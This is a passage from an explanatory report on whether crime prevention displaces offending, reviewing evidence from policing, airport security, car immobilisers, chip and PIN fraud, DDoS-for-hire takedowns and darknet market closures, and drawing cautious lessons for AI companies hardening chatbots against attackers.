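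The figures for displacement differ mainly because CREST counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted observations. A study enters CREST's 38 if it found any sign of any type of displacement anywhere. The 102 evaluations that Guerette and Bowers reviewed contained more than five observations each on average. If every evaluation made five checks, and each check independently had a 26% chance of showing displacement, then 78% of the evaluations would report it at least once:

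1 − 0.74⁵ = 0.78

An area where burglary has moved may well show other changes too, so real checks are not independent and the true share would be lower. Displacement could still appear in 26% of observations and in more than half of all studies without contradiction, but neither figure measures how much crime moved.

The 91% figure for diffusion probably depends more on which studies look for diffusion than on how often it happens. Of the 44 police evaluations that Bowers and colleagues collected, 19 reported diffusion, two reported finding none, and the other 23 mostly did not examine it. Diffusion appears in 43% of all 44 evaluations, but in 90% (19 of 21) if those 23 are left out, which is almost exactly CREST's figure. Criminologists have worried about displacement for decades and tend to report that they looked for it even when they found none, but they may mention diffusion mainly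 when crime near a scheme has fallen. CREST's two percentages therefore cannot support its conclusion that diffusion is more likely than displacement, although the meta-analysis of police work gives that conclusion some support.

CREST's breakdown by type confirms that this research concentrates on place. Of the 38 studies that found displacement, 28 found crime moving to another location, and half of those concerned surveillance, mainly police patrols. Offenders changed their timing mostly when they thought the patrols were temporary. In the only study that found a change of target, burglars switched from homes to businesses after residents marked their property so that police could identify it. Two studies found new methods of burglary after householders fitted better doors or similar protection, and two found a rise in other types of crime.

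### Jersey City, alley gates and Bogotá

Few researchers have set out to study displacement itself. Weisburd and colleagues did so in Jersey City, New Jersey, where police had concentrated on places known for drug dealing and prostitution. In an experiment published in 2006, they observed those places and the areas around them, and talked to the people who worked there. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, by Ratcliffe and Breen, reports that disorder fell significantly in the surrounding areas as well as in the places police had targeted. Prostitution and drug crime followed similar trends, although the drug trend could have been due to chance.

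The interviews help to explain the result. People tended to resist moving and setting up their trade again elsewhere, and some mentioned the danger of working in areas that other offenders controlled. These reasons fit the theory that familiarity and opportunity limit displacement, but they are specific to street markets. Someone who moves from one company's chatbot to another does not have to enter an area that other offenders control.

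Many English houses back on to alleys, which let burglars reach rear doors and windows unseen. After the authorities put lockable gates on some of these alleys, researchers found that more burglars came in through the front or by other routes, a change of method known as tactical displacement. Burglary as a whole still fell substantially in the same area, presumably because entering from the street is riskier and not everybody who had used the alleys was prepared to do it.

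The change of method took time to appear, so an evaluation that ended soon after the gates went up would have recorded the fall in burglary but missed the displacement. Most of the other studies that checked for changes of method had designs too weak to measure them reliably, so the low figure of 22% in the table above is weak evidence that such changes are rare. The alley-gate results suggest that a company that has hardened a chatbot should expect some attackers to find another way in, but that the hardening can still be worthwhile.

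Blattman and colleagues (2021) worked with Bogotá's city government to randomly assign 1,919 streets to receive doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither for eight months. The direct effects on crime were modest and uncertain, and there were signs that property crime had moved to nearby streets. But homicide and rape may have fallen across the city.

The split between property crime and violence fits the view that people who offend for money are more likely to move. That is a concern for companies whose attackers mostly want money. The Bogotá experiment also treated many streets at once, which makes small changes in nearby streets easier to detect. Earlier experiments may have been too small to detect displacement of that size. However, the Bogotá patrols had little direct effect on crime, and a defence that directly prevents more crime can displace the same amount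 and still clearly reduce crime overall.

### What evaluators could have missed

Most evaluators draw the catchment as a ring around the treated area. This makes sense if offenders prefer to stay near places they know, but those places may be miles apart. Researchers found, for example, that people released from prison were more likely to offend near their current and previous homes. An offender who moved from the treated area back to an old neighbourhood across the city would commit crimes outside the ring, and the evaluation would miss them.

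Widening the catchment does not solve the problem, because the same number of displaced crimes is harder to detect in a larger total. Suppose ten crimes move into a catchment that normally has 100 a year. That rise is already hard to tell from chance. In a catchment that normally has 2,000, chance alone will often move the total by 45 or so, and ten extra crimes would not be noticeable. Guerette suggests trying several catchments of different sizes, each chosen because there is a reason for crime to move there, such as a second park some distance from the treated one.

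Ratcliffe and Breen evaluated extra police patrols in the crime hot spots of Camden, New Jersey, where crime fell markedly in the treated area and the benefits spread to the surrounding zone. They argue that the shape of the catchment matters too, because a ring of uniform width can include streets beyond a river, park, busy road or gang boundary that offenders rarely cross. Crimes on those streets are then counted even though the scheme had nothing to do with them. Bowers and colleagues found that almost none of the police evaluations considered whether crime might move in one particular direction. If crime moves into one neighbouring district but falls in the others, the total for the ring may not change.

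Experiments designed to show that a scheme works may also be poor at showing what happened elsewhere. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, Weisburd and Green (1995) used an experiment with police patrols in Minneapolis to argue that conventional studies are unlikely to have much power to detect displacement, partly because researchers try to maximise their chance of finding the main effect. Random assignment makes the treated and control areas comparable on average, but the streets around the treated areas, which form the catchments, may still differ from those around the control areas. A few studies use a separate control area for the catchment, and this gave smaller estimates of diffusion in those that Bowers and colleagues examined.

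Evaluations also leave little time for displacement to appear. Guerette notes that most follow a scheme for less than two years. The alley gates show that offenders can take a while to change their methods, and a scheme could produce diffusion at first and displacement later, once offenders have learned where it applies. Most evaluations compare one period before a scheme with one period after, so they would average the two effects together. They could also easily miss displacement by offenders who need a year to learn a new kind of crime.

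Evaluations miss some displaced crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that does not share its records, or turn to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, or that victims seldom report, such as shoplifting. Many evaluations do not report on displacement at all. Only 40% of the studies in a 2019 meta-analysis of hot-spots policing did. It is hard to know which way this biases the evidence, since evaluators may leave displacement out because they saw no sign of it or because they did not want to spoil a good result.

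Distant diffusion of benefits would be as hard to detect as distant displacement, so these gaps do not show that the reviews are too optimistic about ordinary crime. In two English burglary schemes where evaluators examined successive rings around the treated area, the benefits were greatest next to it and faded with distance. Most burglary is local, so a nearby catchment area probably captures much of any displacement or diffusion.

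The gaps matter more for offenders who can travel or switch easily. The EUCPN generally regards displacement as the exception, but thinks organised crime groups are more likely to find alternatives because they have more experience, money and contacts. It gives the example of human traffickers, who may move to another region or country when a local measure blocks them. Evaluations of locks and patrols include few such offenders, and measuring crime in neighbouring streets would not detect them if they left. An AI company worried about organised fraudsters or a foreign intelligence service therefore cannot assume that the 26% applies to its attackers.

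## When have determined attackers changed target or method?

Terrorist groups, car thieves and drug traffickers have all changed target or method after a defence blocked them. In a few cases, the change may have cancelled the defence's whole benefit. Bank robbers in Australia and cheque fraudsters in Sweden apparently did not move when banks blocked them. None of these people were attacking AI systems, but many planned carefully and wanted something valuable, so they are probably a better guide to serious attackers than the offenders in studies of street patrols.

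### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that hijackings worldwide had averaged more than 16 a quarter, then immediately fell by almost 11 a quarter and stayed lower.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined whether terrorists had turned to other kinds of attack instead. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a method called vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind. A simplified version with only hijackings and kidnappings looks like this:

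hijackings this quarter = a + b × (hijackings last quarter) + c × (kidnappings last quarter) + d × M

M is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so d measures the change that came with them. Kidnappings have an equation of the same form, and a positive d in that one suggests displacement. The past counts are there because terrorism comes in waves. Without them, a wave of kidnappings that had begun in 1972 might look like an effect of the detectors. They also allow an effect to build up. If b is 0.5, c is 0 and d is −7, hijackings fall by 7 in the first quarter, by 10.5 in the second, and eventually by 14:

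−7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −14

These values are invented, but Sandler gives the real estimates. Each quarter, the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings, almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations, or about 19 additional attacks for 14 prevented. Sandler considers the new attacks more harmful to society, which would make the displacement malign. There was some diffusion of benefits too, since threats fell and so did attacks on diplomats.

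Whether the outcome was worse depends on how one weighs the attacks. Counting incidents gives the murder of one diplomat the same weight as the 1985 hijacking of TWA flight 847, which had 153 people aboard. In 2001, a single set of hijackings killed almost 3,000 people.

Some hijackers kept the same target but changed their weapons. They switched from metal guns to plastic ones, and from grenades to bottles of flammable liquid, because detectors could not find the new weapons. Sandler adds that press reports of such tricks let other groups copy them quickly, while the authorities were slow to respond.

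### How strong is the evidence from airports?

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with moderately rigorous evaluations. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime-prevention research, reports that in their analysis of five airport security studies, tighter security was associated on average with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. When the reviewers combined all the attacks, they found no statistically significant effect.

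These averages are consistent with complete displacement, but because the total is not statistically significant, they are also consistent with a modest net fall or rise. The five studies are not independent, since four of them used data from 1968 to 1988. Their agreement may mostly reflect similar methods applied to the same attacks.

The overall number of attacks varies too much to settle the matter. Sandler reproduces State Department figures of 264 international terrorist incidents in 1971, 558 in 1972 and 345 in 1973. Enders and Sandler's estimates imply a net increase of about 5 attacks a quarter, or 20 a year, which would be too small to detect among swings of that size.

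A more serious problem is that many of the blocked hijackers may not have been terrorists. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed 826 attempts from 1947 to 1985 and measured the time from each attempt to the next, which should lengthen if a measure worked. The study had to treat three changes in early 1973 as one because they happened within about a month: metal detectors, police officers at passenger checkpoints, and an agreement in which the United States and Cuba promised to return hijackers or put them on trial. Enders and Sandler's analysis has the same problem, because their M would include the effect of anything else that changed in early 1973 and lasted.

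After the three changes, the rate of new hijacking attempts was about 80% lower for flights from American airports, about 63% lower among hijackers without a terrorist motive, and about 47% lower among terrorists. The result for terrorists was not statistically significant. With only 123 terrorist hijackings, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about a sixth.

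Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings. That seems too strong, because the difference between terrorists and other hijackers could be due to chance, and they call the support for that difference weak. The date they chose may also fit terrorists poorly, because only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States and other countries installed detectors at different times. However, they found no significant effect with later dates either.

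This matters because terrorists who kept hijacking planes had not been forced to switch to other attacks. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The additional hostage-takings and assassinations come to about 76 a year, but even if all 123 terrorist hijackings had taken place in the five years before 1973, that would be only about 25 a year. The 16 hijackings a quarter in Sandler's figures, or 64 a year, must therefore include many by people who wanted money or passage to Cuba, and those who wanted passage to Cuba are unlikely to have switched to assassination. The figures could still be consistent if a group could carry out several kidnappings with the resources of one hijacking, or if the researchers defined terrorism very differently. But some of the apparent displacement probably had other causes.

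The people who wanted money or transport seem mostly to have stopped hijacking, and the defence may also have reduced imitation by making hijackings fail. Dugan and colleagues describe an earlier study, which estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts on average. In their own data, new attempts came faster after a run of successes but not after a run of attempts in general.

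### Embassies and attacks abroad

After the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. Enders and Sandler found that in the long run there were fewer barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold people inside, but more assassinations. According to Sandler, the victims were diplomats and military personnel who had left their secured compounds. This is a clearer example than the airports, because the attackers were targeting much the same people, who were now easier to reach outside the walls. Sandler also mentions terrorists who switched from business people to tourists after the business people hired bodyguards.

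In Bocchino, *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an article from Enders's university, Enders compares terrorist groups to firms. If one kind of attack becomes more expensive, they carry out more of another. Enders concludes that defensive measures do little to stop terrorism and that governments should go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits, which every kind of attack requires. This conclusion follows only if other attacks are close substitutes for the blocked one, and a larger-scale test suggests they often aren't.

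*A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found that attacks on American targets fell both at home and abroad after the security measures that followed September 2001. It used data from 1994 to 2013 and a method similar to the one used for the airports. Sandler had argued that security at home pushed attacks abroad, in which case those abroad should have risen. He noted that in 2000 there were 200 international attacks on American interests and none on American soil, but those figures could also arise if most of the attackers had never considered travelling to the United States. Hsu and colleagues explain that most groups hostile to the United States were busy with local conflicts and only a handful had ever carried out attacks in other countries, so closing the American border to them did little to change their plans.

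Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterwards. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war, it rose by only 18 percentage points. The share can rise without an increase in the number of deadly attacks. For example, 23% of 100 attacks and 64% of 36 attacks are both 23 deadly attacks. Groups may have moved to deadlier methods, or they may only have given up minor attacks.

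### Steering locks and immobilisers

British car thieves in the early 1970s were not an organisation with a cause, yet they moved to older cars once new ones had steering locks. Older cars rose from 79.1% of thefts in 1969 to 94.9% in 1973. Because the overall theft rate stayed roughly constant, thefts of older cars must have gone up by about a fifth:

94.9 ÷ 79.1 = 1.20

This switch was very easy, since an older car of the same kind was often parked in the same street and the thief already knew how to steal it. However, the comparison covers only a few years, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that over a longer period the locks seem to have reduced thefts by people who wanted a car only temporarily.

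The European Union made engine immobilisers, electronic devices that prevent a car from starting without the right key, compulsory in all new cars from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimated that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for thieves who moved to cars without it. One theft was prevented for every 34 cars fitted, which at 50 euros a car is a cost of 1,700 euros per prevented theft. An earlier version, *The engine immobilizer*, used Dutch data on individual car models from 1995 to 2008 and estimated a net reduction of 50%.

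The law made the effect easier to measure. Owners who choose to buy an anti-theft device may live where thieves are active, so comparing their cars with other people's could make the device look useless. Under the law, a car's year of manufacture determined whether it had one, so the researchers could compare cars with and without the device and check whether thefts of unprotected cars rose.

Both countries protected only new cars, so partial coverage can't by itself explain why the results differed. One likely explanation is how long each defence had been spreading. In 1973 a British thief could still choose from a huge number of cars without locks. By 2008 a Dutch car without an immobiliser was usually at least ten years old, so a thief who wanted a valuable car had few unprotected options. Immobilisers may also have been harder to defeat than locks. If time is the main explanation, the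 British result applies to the early years of a defence.

Thieves who cannot start a car without its key may break into a house to steal the key, or rob the driver. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists break-ins to vehicles and carjacking among the changes that evaluators of car security should look for. The 40% reduction probably already allows for cars taken with stolen keys, since a count of stolen cars would include most of them. But the count would not include the harm of the burglary or robbery that supplied the key. Thefts could therefore become fewer but more frightening, and one would need to know how often these burglaries and robberies happened before calling the displacement benign.

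### Traffickers at the port of Rotterdam

The port of Rotterdam is the closest of these cases to a planned attack on a well-guarded asset. One study in the CREST review found that after the authorities introduced measures to make the port harder to use for smuggling, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. These employees, some from port companies and others from government agencies, got round security checks for the traffickers or supplied information and access cards.

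CREST classifies this as perpetrator displacement because new offenders appeared. From the traffickers' side, it looks more like tactical displacement, since the organisations still wanted cocaine out of the same port and had found another way to get it. If traffickers did recruit the employees, they could recruit a replacement for anyone who was removed.

CREST doesn't report how many employees were corrupt before and after the measures, so the size of the shift is unknown, and better security may also have exposed corruption that already existed. The shift is still plausible, because insiders who can provide access become more valuable when breaking in is harder. That would also be a reason for an AI company to worry about its staff.

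Other organised offenders have made smaller changes. When New York sent special narcotics teams into several neighbourhoods in the early 1990s, dealers moved their sales from the street into the foyers of apartment buildings. CREST also mentions a study in which pirates changed their tactics after ships or waters became better guarded. In each case the new method was close to the old one, as one would expect if larger changes are harder to make.

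### Banks and cheques

Australian banks carried out extensive hardening, and bank robberies fell. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports no sign of an increase in robberies of corner shops, petrol stations, betting shops, motels or people in the street.

In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud. Researchers looked for increases in a range of other crimes they thought the fraudsters might commit instead, and found none.

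Both findings depend on which alternatives were counted, since a bank robber who took up selling drugs would not show up in a count of petrol station robberies. Still, shops and passers-by were the obvious alternative targets for a robber. If most robbers had moved to them and kept up their income, they would have had to commit many more robberies, because a till holds much less than a bank.

### What separates the two groups

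The table sets out the results. Where a case has no figure, the evidence gives only the direction of the change.

| Defence | At the defended target | Elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport metal detectors | 14 fewer hijackings a quarter | About 19 more hostage-takings and assassinations a quarter | No clear reduction, but some of the rise may have other causes |
| Fortified US embassies | From about 8 attacks a quarter to just over 3 | More assassinations outside | Unclear |
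| Steering locks, Britain | New cars fell from 20.9% to 5.1% of thefts | Thefts of older cars rose by about a fifth | No reduction at first |
| Engine immobilisers | Thefts fell | Some displacement to unprotected cars | About 40% fewer thefts |
| Security at Rotterdam port | Harder to smuggle unaided | Traffickers gained help from employees | Unknown |
| Hardened banks, Australia | Robberies fell | No increase found | Fewer robberies |
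| Identity checks on cheques, Sweden | Fraud fell greatly | No increase found | Less fraud |

Commitment explains some of this. Terrorist groups and drug traffickers have money, members and a lasting goal, so the organisation survives a blocked plan and looks for another. But the British car thieves had none of these and still moved, and the committed groups that Hsu and colleagues studied did not increase their attacks on Americans abroad. It is also easy to infer how committed people were from whether they moved, as with the women in Finsbury Park.

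The availability of a close substitute fits more of the cases. An older car did the same job as a new one, and a kidnapping could bring a terrorist group much of the publicity of a hijacking. A corner shop was a poor substitute for a bank, and hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba had few other crimes that would get them there. The pattern also holds for motorcycle thefts in Germany, where the annual number fell by about 100,000 between 1980 and 1986, after riders had to wear helmets, while annual car thefts rose by only about 6,000.

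A defence with partial coverage can leave close substitutes unprotected. Steering locks left millions of similar cars exposed, whereas the Swedish procedures presumably applied wherever someone tried to cash a cheque, so a fraudster could not go to another branch instead. Immobilisers began as a partial defence but became a nearly complete one as they spread through the fleet. An evaluation soon after a defence is introduced may therefore overstate displacement if coverage is still growing. It may also understate displacement if attackers need time to find a new method, as they did after the alley gates went up.

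Applying these cases to AI is an inference, but they suggest that an attacker's goal is a better starting point than its determination. A fraudster who can use any capable chatbot is like the British car thief, and online crimes such as card fraud may offer an even larger number of close substitutes. An intelligence service that wants the weights of one particular model is more like the Rotterdam traffickers, who had several ways to get through one port. Hardening the software would therefore be more likely to change the service's method than its target.

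## Do online attackers switch more easily than burglars?

A burglar who gives up on one street has to travel to another and learn his way around it. An online attacker can try a target in another country a minute later at no extra cost, and can try thousands of targets at once. Many online attackers don't need to master a method, because other criminals sell it ready-made. One example is the booter, a site that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, *Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025). If police close one booter, its customers only have to find another.

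Online attackers also face obstacles to switching. A fraudster who clones bank cards may not know how to write malicious software. They could buy it instead, but if the seller cheats them, they can't go to the police. Sellers who move to a new market lose the good reviews that attracted customers. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) followed 31 large illegal markets between 2013 and 2019, 24 of which closed abruptly because of police raids or scams. Much of the work of running such services is also tedious and poorly rewarded, according to *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers.

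### Card fraud after chip and PIN

In January 2005, customers in British shops began typing a four-digit code instead of signing, under the chip and PIN scheme. The code became compulsory in February 2006 in shops that had the equipment, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*. Losses at British retailers fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, Electronic Payments International reported, and fraud with cards stolen in the post fell by 91%.

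Britain's new chip card system did nothing to protect purchases by phone, post or internet, where a criminal needs only the card's details. Fraud on these purchases, called card-not-present fraud, rose by 21% in the first year. British cards also kept their magnetic stripe, so criminals could copy it onto a fake card and use that card in a country whose machines did not yet read chips. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* puts losses from this fraud abroad at £23.8 million in 2004 and £113.2 million in 2007, when it made up almost four-fifths of all losses to counterfeit British cards.

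The table gives losses for both kinds of fraud. The figures up to 2010 come from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*, and the later ones come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body.

| Year | Card-not-present fraud | Counterfeit cards |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | £212.7m | £98.6m |
| 2007 | £290.5m | £144.3m |
| 2008 | £328.4m | £169.8m |
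| 2009 | £266.4m | £80.9m |
| 2010 | £226.9m | £47.6m |
| 2016 | £432.3m | £36.9m |
| 2018 | £506.4m | £16.3m |
| 2023 | £360.5m | £4.7m |
| 2025 | £423.5m | £4.7m |

Card fraud of all kinds reached a record £610 million in 2008. But online shopping was growing fast in those years, and card-not-present fraud would probably have risen even if shops had never changed their tills. American Banker reports that web sales rose from £3.5 billion in 2000 to £34 billion in 2007, while card-not-present fraud only tripled. On those figures, fraud per pound of sales fell by about two-thirds:

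3 ÷ (34 ÷ 3.5) = 0.31

This comparison overstates how well the banks did, because the fraud figure includes phone and mail orders and the sales figure does not. In 2000 people probably still did much of their remote shopping by phone and post, so total remote sales must have grown much more slowly than web sales.

Spending on all cards is a fairer yardstick. Fraud took 0.14% of it in 2004 and 0.12% in 2008, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. If the share had stayed at 0.14%, losses in 2008 would have been about £710 million:

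610 × (0.14 ÷ 0.12) = 712

So even in the worst year, losses were perhaps £100 million lower than if fraud had grown in step with spending. This estimate is very approximate because the two percentages are rounded.

The growth of online shopping can't explain the fraud abroad, because criminals were still copying magnetic stripes and taking the copies to machines that still accepted them. This is about as clear a case of displacement as national statistics can provide. The displacement ended much as car theft did in the Netherlands, where thieves gradually ran out of cars without immobilisers. UK Finance attributes the long fall in counterfeit losses to the spread of chips in Britain and then around the world.

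Card-not-present fraud fell by almost a third between 2008 and 2010, then climbed to a new high. One reason for the rise may be who bore the losses. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* puts the cost of chip and PIN at £1–2 billion, and suggests banks had a strong interest in it because fraud in shops was more likely to cost them money. Card-not-present losses were mainly spread across so many merchants that none had as much reason to pay for a defence. The post also warns that banks may have passed some online losses on to customers. If so, part of the fall after 2008 was an accounting change.

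### Deceiving the customer instead

Banks later began to confirm many online payments with a one-time passcode sent to the customer. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing the code. The codes still made each fraud less profitable. Between 2016 and 2025 the average loss per card-not-present case fell from £300 to £132, but the number of cases rose from 1.44 million to 3.20 million, so total losses barely changed. Criminals made up for smaller takings by finding more victims, which a burglar could hardly do on the same scale.

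In authorised fraud, criminals persuade victims to make the payment themselves. Comparable figures begin in 2020. Between then and 2025, losses to unauthorised fraud, such as stolen card details, fell by about £80 million, from £783.8 million to £703.4 million. Losses to authorised fraud rose by about £156 million, from £420.7 million to £576.4 million. If the whole rise were displacement, it would be almost twice as large as the fall in unauthorised fraud.

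That is probably too pessimistic. There is no control group, and nobody knows whether the people who run investment scams used to steal card details. Victims of romance and investment scams can also take years to realise they have been scammed, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 occurred in earlier years.

The changes within authorised fraud fit displacement better. In some scams, the criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, for example by posing as the victim's solicitor. Banks can catch some of these by checking the payee's name against the account. Diverted payments fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, but for a fake investment or product, so a name check is little help. Losses to these scams rose by 35% in 2025. UK Finance wants technology companies to share the cost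 of fraud, so it has an interest in the view that fraud has moved from banks to social media, but its figures are at least consistent with that view.

Defences can still reduce this kind of fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. An independent review for the regulator found that the country's policies on these scams had reduced losses in the first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). But authorised losses rose by 19% in 2025. Both can be true if losses would have risen further without the rule, which does not cover every payment.

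### Taking down DDoS-for-hire sites

Police takedowns are a better test of displacement than card fraud, because they happen on a known day and researchers can count attacks week by week. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks with honeypots, which are decoy machines that attackers try to enlist in their floods. They also collected the running totals that booters advertise on their own websites. Their regression predicts the logarithm of the number of weekly attacks from the long-term trend, the time of year and a term for each disruption. For a takedown in December 2018 that term was −0.393, which means that attacks ran at about two-thirds of the predicted level:

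e^(−0.393) = 0.675

The table sets out the main disruptions that Collier and colleagues and Vu and colleagues studied.

| Disruption | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
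| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | None |

The forum's closure had the longest-lasting effect, although police seized nothing. It removed the place where customers found and compared booters, which probably hindered switching more than closing any one booter did.

In December 2018 the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Smaller booters also gained customers, but an influx could stop their services from working properly. From March 2019 booters' own attack totals grew again, while the honeypots recorded little growth. Collier and colleagues think booters had begun to send traffic directly from networks of hijacked computers, which the honeypots could not detect. An evaluation that relied on the honeypots alone would have missed this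 change and overstated the lasting benefit of the closures.

Some operators had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that the owner of one seized booter had registered a spare web address in June 2018 and left it unused. Three days after the seizure, that address was among the million most visited in the world.

The December 2022 takedown hit 48 booters, of which 23 never returned and 25 came back after a median of 19 hours. Vu and colleagues used four separate sources of attack data, and in all of them attacks fell, then recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the researchers treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The first round had probably already driven out the least committed operators,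 which would explain why the second had so little effect.

Police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a warning page run by the researchers, who could therefore see some of what customers did next. About a quarter of the 653,107 IP addresses that visited the page arrived through more than one seized site, so at least that share of visitors seem to have known of an alternative. The page could not record visits to booters that were still open. The booters that returned attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before, yet the number of attacks recovered. The two largest surviving booters grew no faster than before, so customers had probably moved to new, smaller booters or to other kinds of attack.

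### Closing darknet markets

Darknet markets are websites that people reach through anonymising software, mostly to buy drugs with bitcoin. In November 2014, police in 17 countries closed several of them in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, studied five large markets, including three that the police closed. They used copies of the sites that an independent researcher saved over the 41 weeks up to and including the operation and the 21 weeks after it. They matched dealers by username, allowing for small spelling changes, and used the number of customer reviews as a stand-in for sales.

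Only 6% of the dealers who had sold solely on the closed markets appeared on the two surviving ones within four weeks, and 8% within 12 weeks. By comparison, 81% of the dealers who had sold solely on the surviving markets were still there after 12 weeks. Sales fell on the surviving markets too, which seems to be a diffusion of benefits from the operation. But sales recovered after about nine weeks and then far exceeded their old level, and prices hardly changed.

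The 8% almost certainly understates displacement. A dealer who feared that police had linked him to his old username would choose a new one, and he would appear in the data as having quit. Others may have gone to smaller markets or back to selling in person. Some of the recovery probably came from new dealers replacing old ones. Payment records may measure displacement better, because someone who changes username may keep the same bitcoin wallet. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* used such records and found that users moved quickly to other markets after a closure and that total trade dropped only temporarily.

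Police exploited this tendency to move in Operation Bayonet in 2017. After they closed AlphaBay, many of its users moved to another market, Hansa, not knowing that Dutch police were monitoring it. Police then closed Hansa too. A week later, activity peaked on forums about a third market, Dream Market, which *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) interprets as a sign that users had moved there. Forum posts are weak evidence of movement, since people also talk about markets they do not use. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) analysed who traded with whom, and found that the network of buyers who used several markets had fully recovered by 2019. It also found that the network of sellers who dealt directly with one another shrank in 2017 and 2018.

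Sellers may therefore find it harder to move than buyers, perhaps because they lose their reputation and have more to fear from the police. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, a separate study of 39 markets, found 627 fewer dealer names after Operation Onymous and 910 fewer after the later closure of Evolution, then the largest market. Losing a large marketplace seems to drive out many sellers for a time. Demand remained, though, and Archetyp, which European police closed in June 2025, had more than half a million active users, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*.

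### Does AI make a new method cheaper to learn?

AI tools could make switching easier by teaching attackers unfamiliar methods or by doing the work for them. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reported UK Finance's claim that AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" to fraud. Researchers who have studied criminals' own discussions have found less change than that claim suggests.

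Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI mostly helped skilled people, who used it to write routine code and check for errors. Less skilled people got little out of AI coding tools because they could already use scripts that others had written. Beginners also valued the sense of belonging that came with learning from other hackers, which a chatbot does not replace. AI had its largest effects on activities where criminals had already automated much of the work, such as creating fake social media accounts, running some romance scams and messaging potential victims.

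The data end in 2025, and AI tools have since become much better at writing software. The finding about beginners could already be out of date, especially if newer tools can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting code for a person to run.

A later study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), sorted discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages of a fraud. AI came up mostly in the capability-building stage, where it had become routine. In the two stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the money, AI came up only eight times in more than 1,000 recorded events. The first mentions in those stages came 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. What criminals discuss on forums may differ from what they do, and the most successful have little reason to share their methods. Still, the result suggests that a fraudster who switches method with AI's help may save time on preparation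 but still face the problem of turning stolen accounts into money.

Neither study measured switching. For displacement, though, skilled people's gains matter more than beginners' lack of gains, because blocked attackers were already attacking. Someone who can write a phishing site and wants to try stealing passwords with malware is much more like the skilled users in Hughes and colleagues' study than the beginners.

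The earlier model of an attacker's choice shows how much a lower switching cost could matter. After the company hardened its chatbot, an attacker to whom the goal was worth 40 gave up, because stealing an account cost 15 and was worth only 1 to them. If AI cut that cost to 5 and changed nothing else, stealing an account would be worth more than the outside option of 10:

0.4 × 40 − 5 = 11

The attacker would therefore move instead of stopping. In the example with 80 such attackers and 20 who are more committed, all 100 would now steal accounts, and the expected number of successful attacks after the hardening would be 40 instead of 8. That is still fewer than the 60 before it, but most of the benefit would be lost. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured how much easier AI makes it to switch from one attack to another.

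### Discouraging people online

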